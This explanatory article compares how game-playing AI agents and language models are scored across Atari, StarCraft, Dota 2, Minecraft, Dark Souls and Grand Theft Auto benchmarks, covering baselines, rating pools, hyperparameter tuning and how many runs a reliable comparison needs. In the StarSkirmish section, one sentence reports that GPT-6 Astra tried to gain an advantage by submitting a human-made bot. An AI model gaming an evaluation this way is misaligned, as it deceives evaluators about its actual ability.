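Rainbow's median human-normalised score of about 200% on Atari, AlphaStar's rating of 6,275 in StarCraft II and DreamerV3's diamonds in 0.4% of Minecraft episodes all measure how well an agent plays, but they use different scales and cannot be converted into one another. On the Atari scale, 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of one games tester. StarCraft II's matchmaking rating (MMR) has no natural zero, so only the differences between players' ratings are meaningful. The share of Minecraft episodes with a diamond depends on how long an episode lasts and which shortcuts the rules allow.

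Scores in different games have different zeros and units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Converting between the temperature scales is easy because people can put both thermometers in the same water, but games have no such shared reference point. AlphaStar cannot play Dota 2, and OpenAI Five cannot play Minecraft. DreamerV3's algorithm ran on both Atari and Minecraft, but it trained a separate agent for each task, and its two results do not establish which was the greater achievement.

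### The cases side by side

The table gives the conditions of one well-known experiment for each case, with training budgets converted to play time where possible.

| Case | What the agent receives | Decisions a second | Opponent | Human baseline | Training budget | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, DQN | Last four screens | 15 | The game itself | One games tester | 200 million frames (38 days) | Human-normalised score |
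| StarCraft II, first SC2LE agents | Feature layers | 2.8 | Easiest built-in AI | A novice and a Grandmaster, in mini-games only | 600 million decisions (6.8 years) | Wins; mini-game points |
| StarCraft II, AlphaStar in 2019 | List of units and overview map | At most 4.4 | People with similar ratings | About 90,000 ranked players | 971,000 human matches, then 44 days in the league | MMR |
| SMACv2 | Units within each agent's sight | 2.8 | Built-in AI | None | 10 million decisions (41 days) | Battles won |
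| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | About 16,000 values | 7.5 | Professional teams and the public | The opposing teams | 45,000 years | Matches won; private TrueSkill rating |
| Minecraft, DreamerV3 | Small image, inventory, health | 20 | None | None | 100 million decisions (58 days) | Episodes with a diamond |
| Dark Souls, PPO and DQN | One small image | 4 | A boss | None | 100,000 decisions (7 hours) | Fights won |
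| Grand Theft Auto V, GTAGym | Screenshots | Game waits | Simulated drivers and pursuers | Three people who had finished the game | General-purpose models | Tasks completed |

No two rows of the table match in more than two columns. The first SC2LE agents and AlphaStar both played full matches of StarCraft II, but the SC2LE agents faced the weakest scripted opponent, while AlphaStar faced people. They also played different versions of the game, and many SMAC papers differ from one another in the same way.

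Even a single study can use several measures. In the Dark Souls experiments, the reward for PPO and DQN gave winning by far the most weight, whereas SCOPE maximised the player's remaining health plus the damage to the boss, on a scale from 0 to 200. An agent can score well on that scale without beating the boss, so Gezgin and colleagues counted wins separately.

### Training budgets in play time

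Researchers state budgets in frames, decisions, game steps or episodes. Converting them to hours of play makes them easier to compare:

- Atari: 200 million frames ÷ 60 frames a second ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or 38 days
- SC2LE: 600 million decisions × 8 game steps ÷ 22.4 game steps a second ≈ 214 million seconds, or 6.8 years
- Dark Souls: 100,000 decisions ÷ 4 decisions a second = 25,000 seconds, or just under 7 hours

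The StarCraft II figure is based on the game's "fast" speed. At its "normal" speed of 16 game steps a second, the same training would amount to 9.5 years.

Play time and the number of decisions can give quite different impressions of how much training an agent had. The SC2LE agents made 12 times as many decisions as DQN did on Atari but played for 64 times as long, because they acted less often. The Dark Souls agents had exactly as many decisions as the Atari 100k benchmark allows, but over almost four times as much play time. The number of decisions better measures how many choices an agent could learn from, while play time better measures how much of a game it has seen.

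Neither unit measures how long the researchers had to wait. On a tournament map, Vinyals and colleagues could run one copy of StarCraft II at 200 to 700 game steps a second, 9 to 31 times the "fast" speed. At that rate, one copy would take 79 to 278 days to produce 6.8 years of play. The 64 copies they used would take between one and about four days, if they did not slow one another down. Dark Souls runs only in real time, so giving DQN the 50 million decisions it gets on Atari would take 145 days per boss with one copy and about five days with 30, not counting the resets between fights.

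Play time also excludes what an agent learned from people. The Video PreTraining agent's network had learned from 70,000 hours (eight years) of video before the agent began reinforcement learning in Minecraft. Play time hardly applies to general-purpose language models, since their training data may include guides, forum posts and code about the game.

### Who counts as human

A human baseline is supposed to solve the problem of units, but it introduces a new one. In the mini-game DefeatRoaches, random play scored 1 point, DeepMind's novice tester 41, a Grandmaster 215 and the FullyConv agent 100. On the human-normalised scale, the agent's result is either

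100 × (100 − 1) / (41 − 1) ≈ 248%

or

100 × (100 − 1) / (215 − 1) ≈ 46%

The agent's play is the same in both calculations, but it is clearly superhuman in the first and less than half as good as a person's in the second. The first figure is also less impressive than it looks, because random search, which only picks the best of many untrained networks, scored 51, or 125% of the tester's level.

The same calculation for all seven mini-games, counting a score "below 1" as 0, gives the following results:

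| Mini-game | Random play | FullyConv | Tester | Grandmaster | FullyConv, % of tester | FullyConv, % of Grandmaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToBeacon | 1 | 26 | 26 | 28 | 100 | 93 |
| CollectMineralShards | 17 | 103 | 133 | 177 | 74 | 54 |
| FindAndDefeatZerglings | 4 | 45 | 46 | 61 | 98 | 72 |
| DefeatRoaches | 1 | 100 | 41 | 215 | 248 | 46 |
| DefeatZerglingsAndBanelings | 23 | 62 | 729 | 727 | 6 | 6 |
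| CollectMineralsAndGas | 12 | 3,978 | 6,880 | 7,566 | 58 | 53 |
| BuildMarines | below 1 | 3 | 138 | 133 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | | | 84 | 46 |

In two of the games the novice did slightly better than the Grandmaster, so a stronger player does not always set a higher baseline. DefeatRoaches accounts for most of the gap between the averages. Without it, the agent's average against the tester would be 56%.

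Changing the baseline can even change which agent has the higher average over several games, because each baseline gives the games different weights. A point in DefeatRoaches counts more than five times as much on the tester's scale as on the Grandmaster's. Within one game, the order stays the same because both agents' scores shrink or grow together. With the tester as 100%, Atari-net averages 82.6% over the seven games and FullyConv LSTM 82.3%. With the Grandmaster as 100%, Atari-net averages 45.2% and FullyConv LSTM 45.9%. The network with the higher average therefore depends on the baseline, though the gaps are far too small to show that either network is better.

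Comparing an agent with a whole population of players is more informative than comparing it with one person. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players on its server, and OpenAI estimated that its agent reached about the 95th percentile with newly added Dota 2 heroes. But the same percentile can represent very different levels of skill in different games, because the player populations differ. People who play ranked StarCraft II matches, for example, have usually practised much more than visitors to a simple browser game.

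### Why ratings hold only inside one pool

A rating predicts the results of games within one group of players. In the Elo system, player A beats player B with a probability of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any prediction.

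Rating systems also use different units. To win 80% of games, a player needs a lead of about 241 points in Elo, 478 points in Blizzard's model for MMR and 8.3 points on OpenAI's TrueSkill scale. Converting between these units is easy, but aligning the scales' zero points is hard because players in separate pools never play each other. The finished AlphaStar is rated 6,275 as Protoss on Battle.net and 2,968 in the small pool of *AlphaStar Unplugged*, and both ratings are correct relative to the opponents in their own pools.

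Researchers can use a shared opponent, such as the built-in AI, to line up the ratings of two pools only if skill is a single quantity, so that whoever does better against that opponent also wins the direct match. This does not hold in StarCraft, where TStarBot2 did better than TStarBot1 against the strongest built-in AI but lost all their direct matches. Neither result predicted how they would do against people, who beat both most of the time.

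### Rankings that change with the game

Researchers could compare algorithms across games without comparable scores if the algorithms ranked the same in each game. Evidence from Atari suggests that rankings may not carry over, even though all Atari games share one interface.

Castro trained DQN and Rainbow five times each and compared their interquartile means on different groups of Atari games. The ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games, even though Rainbow is an improved version of DQN and would be expected to rank higher. The ranking of the first SC2LE agents also varied by task. Atari-net was the best of the three networks in DefeatRoaches, FullyConv in CollectMineralsAndGas, and FullyConv LSTM in BuildMarines, where Atari-net failed.

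Rankings also depend on *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that researchers fix before training. The paper that introduced the Atari 100k benchmark reported that SimPLe, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it, beat Rainbow. Another group then changed only Rainbow's hyperparameters to suit the short training time, and the resulting agent, Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SimPLe. CURL later appeared to beat DER because of a different scoring method, so two successive claims of progress on this benchmark depended partly on differences in tuning or scoring.

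Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, suggest that the original Rainbow was overly tuned to 200 million frames and DER to 100,000 decisions. To find out how general the problem is, they studied 12 hyperparameters in DER and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN, on 26 Atari games. They trained both agents for 100,000 decisions and for 10 million decisions (40 million frames), with five runs for each setting and 108,000 training runs in total.

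They wanted to know whether the best value of a setting in one situation is still the best in another. For this they defined the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency (THC) score. For each situation, they rank the possible values of a hyperparameter by the agent's final performance. Values whose results overlap share an averaged rank, so that small random differences do not count. They then calculate

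THC = average over all values of (worst rank − best rank) / (number of values − 1)

Suppose three learning rates rank 1, 2 and 3 in one game and 3, 2 and 1 in another. Their ranks change by 2, 0 and 2 places, and dividing these changes by 2 and averaging them gives a score of 0.67. If the order were the same in both games, the score would be 0. A high score suggests that the hyperparameter needs tuning again, but because the score uses only ranks, it does not measure how many points an agent loses with the wrong value.

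The ranking of the values stayed mostly the same from one agent to the other. It often changed between the short and long training runs, sometimes nearly reversing, and it also changed between games. With DrQ(ε), for instance, the batch sizes that worked best in Asterix and Gopher were among the worst in Battle Zone and Kangaroo.

Any study that applies an Atari algorithm to a new game risks using settings that do not suit it. Gezgin and colleagues, for example, trained PPO in Dark Souls with settings close to the usual Atari ones. If good settings do not transfer even from Asterix to Battle Zone, they may well fail in a three-dimensional fight with four decisions a second.

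### Language models in 2026

Two recent benchmarks use StarCraft: Brood War to test general-purpose language models, but they measure very different abilities. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), a model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. In that time it can compile the bot, play practice games and read their logs. After the hour, the bot plays without the model's help. In *Brood War Bench* (Swerdlow), models play each other live and have to think while the game continues.

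OpenAI's Astra model came first in both. At its highest effort setting, it won all 18 of its live games, but Swerdlow judged that no model played beyond beginner level and that a beginner using one simple early attack would have beaten them all. Astra issued 12.6 actions per minute, well below the human range. In StarSkirmish, the bots that GPT-6 Astra wrote won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. How well Astra appears to play StarCraft therefore depends on the opponents and rules.

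Thinking for longer can hurt a model in live play but not in StarSkirmish, where it can think for minutes at no risk. In live play, GPT-5.6 Sol won 13 of 18 games at medium effort and 11 at the highest setting, which is too small a gap to be a real difference. But Swerdlow saw models, especially older ones, lose because they treated the game as turn-based. In one run, Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a combat unit. In StarSkirmish, the best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against strong bots.

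StarSkirmish changed how it scored models within three weeks. The first version, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026), used Elo ratings from a tournament in which each bot played every other bot six times. Language models wrote 50 of the 62 bots, so about 80% of a model's games were against other bots written by language models. Adding a new model would have changed the pool and every model's rating. Version 0.2 instead reports the win rate against a fixed list of 13 bots, so a later model can be added without replaying the old games.

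The two versions also produced different rankings. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place in the first version, but in the second it was one of three models that scored between 37 and 39, clearly behind first place. The reason for the drop is unknown because McPheeters changed the software around the models, their reasoning effort, the opponents and the scoring at the same time. Chance also plays a part, since the best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five bots were 18 points apart. A model may also use a bot it didn't write. Lane (2026) reports in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* that GPT-6 Astra tried to gain an advantage with a bot that a person had made.

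*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) is a separate Atari test for vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The models play 20 games. Each run lasts 30 seconds, the game pauses while the model thinks, and there are no sticky actions. Fu and colleagues also tested trained reinforcement learning agents on the 16 games for which they found published agents. These agents ranked first on 14 of them.

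The comparison is unusual in putting the models and the trained agents under the same rules, but each trained agent had specialised in one game. The models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the best ones available now. The scores also don't fit on the usual Atari scale, because each run lasts half a minute, a sixtieth of the standard time limit. Fu and colleagues count 30 frames as a second where other researchers count 60, so a run may cover only 15 seconds of play on the original console.

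Benchmarks based on Grand Theft Auto V also measure progress differently. GTAGym rebuilds the missions, while *ZETA* (2026) uses 47 stages of ten missions in the original game. An agent has five attempts at each stage, with up to 20 minutes of game time, and events in the game determine whether it succeeds. Success rates on the two benchmarks are therefore not interchangeable.

Small changes in the rules also affect scores within GTAGym. Chen and colleagues normally let a model hold a key for up to one second per decision, and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 62.1% of the three-dimensional tasks under that limit. It completed 66.3% with a half-second limit and 60.5% with a two-second limit. The shorter limit gave the model more frequent pictures but more than doubled the text and images it had to process. The surrounding software also affected the order of the models. Kimi-K3 scored 28.4% to Qwen3.8-27B's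 24.2% with the simple setup, but 33.1% to Qwen's 34.2% with Codex.

### Fixed protocols and fair tuning

The most direct remedy is to standardize the evaluation rules. SABER does this for Atari, *AlphaStar Unplugged* for StarCraft II, and the list of 13 bots for StarSkirmish. A fixed protocol makes results comparable within one game, where much of the disagreement arises, but not across games.

The protocol also affects what the score rewards. Fu and colleagues chose 30-second runs partly because scores varied too much when a run ended at game over. The time limit cut the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores in Demon Attack from 36.3 to 13.7. Ending runs at game over had also made scores sensitive to the instructions. In Phoenix, adding a sentence that told the model to avoid bombs raised its average from 177.9 to 195.4. Fixing the time removed this effect, but also much of the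 reward for staying alive, which matters a great deal in an ordinary Atari game.

Another remedy is to retune the older algorithm whenever researchers test a new one under new conditions. The case of SimPLe and Rainbow strongly supports this. In a simpler example from Castro, DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its original optimiser with a newer one. But retuning takes time and money. Researchers who have spent months on their own method have little reason to spend as much time on a rival's, and laboratories with small budgets cannot afford to. Giving every algorithm the same tuning budget, as Gorsane and colleagues proposed for SMAC, at least lets readers see how much tuning each one received.

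Researchers can also forbid tuning for individual games. DreamerV3 used the same learning settings in eight domains, and *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) tests only algorithms that leave the user no hyperparameters to set. Such tests indicate what performance someone with a new problem and little computing power can expect, while scores from carefully tuned algorithms indicate how well a method can perform at its best. The first kind of result is probably more useful in practice, since most users will not be able to tune an algorithm thoroughly. But developers still have to choose the single configuration, and it may favour the games they used to choose it.

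### What benchmarks cannot explain

Jordan and colleagues doubt that better benchmarking alone can solve the problem, because a reliable comparison takes too many runs. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic test problems, about 334,000 times for each combination, to measure each algorithm's performance almost exactly. They then drew small samples from the results, treated each sample as a separate study, and checked whether its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values.

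With few runs, the confidence intervals either missed the true value too often or were too wide to tell the algorithms apart. Jordan and colleagues conclude that researchers need at least 100 runs of each algorithm on each problem, but many highly cited papers used one, three or five. Even with 100 runs, the intervals averaged 0.15 wide, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1.

The usual summaries can also hide the worst runs. Tanaka and Mahmood found that 30% of PPO's runs failed on a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum, and that these runs fell outside one standard deviation of the average.

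Running an algorithm 100 times is impractical for large games. At Aitchison and colleagues' estimated prices, 100 runs of Rainbow on 57 Atari games would cost more than a million dollars. Repeating AlphaStar's league 100 times would occupy its 384 chips for 12 years. Jordan and colleagues also found that testing on more environments reduces the uncertainty. Many small games are therefore better suited to comparing algorithms than one very large game, an advantage that Atari has kept over its successors. Jordan and colleagues' estimate of 100 runs comes from small problems and a particular way of combining scores, and Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer on Atari when they used the interquartile mean. This difference matters little for a project like AlphaStar, which has only a single run.

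Jordan and colleagues object to the computing power that benchmarks require, but their main objection is that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked well but not why. In their survey of reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine-learning conference, 91% of those with experiments measured performance, and only about 35% included controlled experiments designed to explain how an algorithm works. They call such experiments *scientific testing* and want them to have the same standing as performance measurements. Scientific testing can also need less computing power, since a researcher can choose a question that fits what is available.

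In AtariBench, Fu and colleagues noticed that models sometimes described an object's earlier position as its current one. They took 28 such situations and asked the models again, once with the full history of the game and once with only the current picture. The models made errors about positions in 39.3% of cases with the history and in 10.7% without it. More information about the past can therefore make a model worse at interpreting the current picture, an effect the ranking does not show. POPGym Arcade similarly reports that memory can hurt agents in games that do not need it, although the two studies tested very different systems.

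Reaction time is a clearer case of a finding that applies across games. In GTAGym, GPT-6.1 Sol failed every task with moving opponents once the simulated world no longer paused for it. The same weakness appeared in Brood War Bench and in the League of Legends benchmark LOLPlay. The three benchmarks' scores have no common unit, but someone who knows the cause can predict that a slow model will do badly in Dark Souls and much better in a turn-based card game. The evidence from Brood War Bench and LOLPlay is weaker because only GTAGym varied the pause while keeping everything else the same.

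Jordan and colleagues do not want to abolish benchmarks, and large games help reveal a weakness of controlled tests. A property that matters in a small test may matter less in a full game such as StarCraft II, where it is combined with many others.
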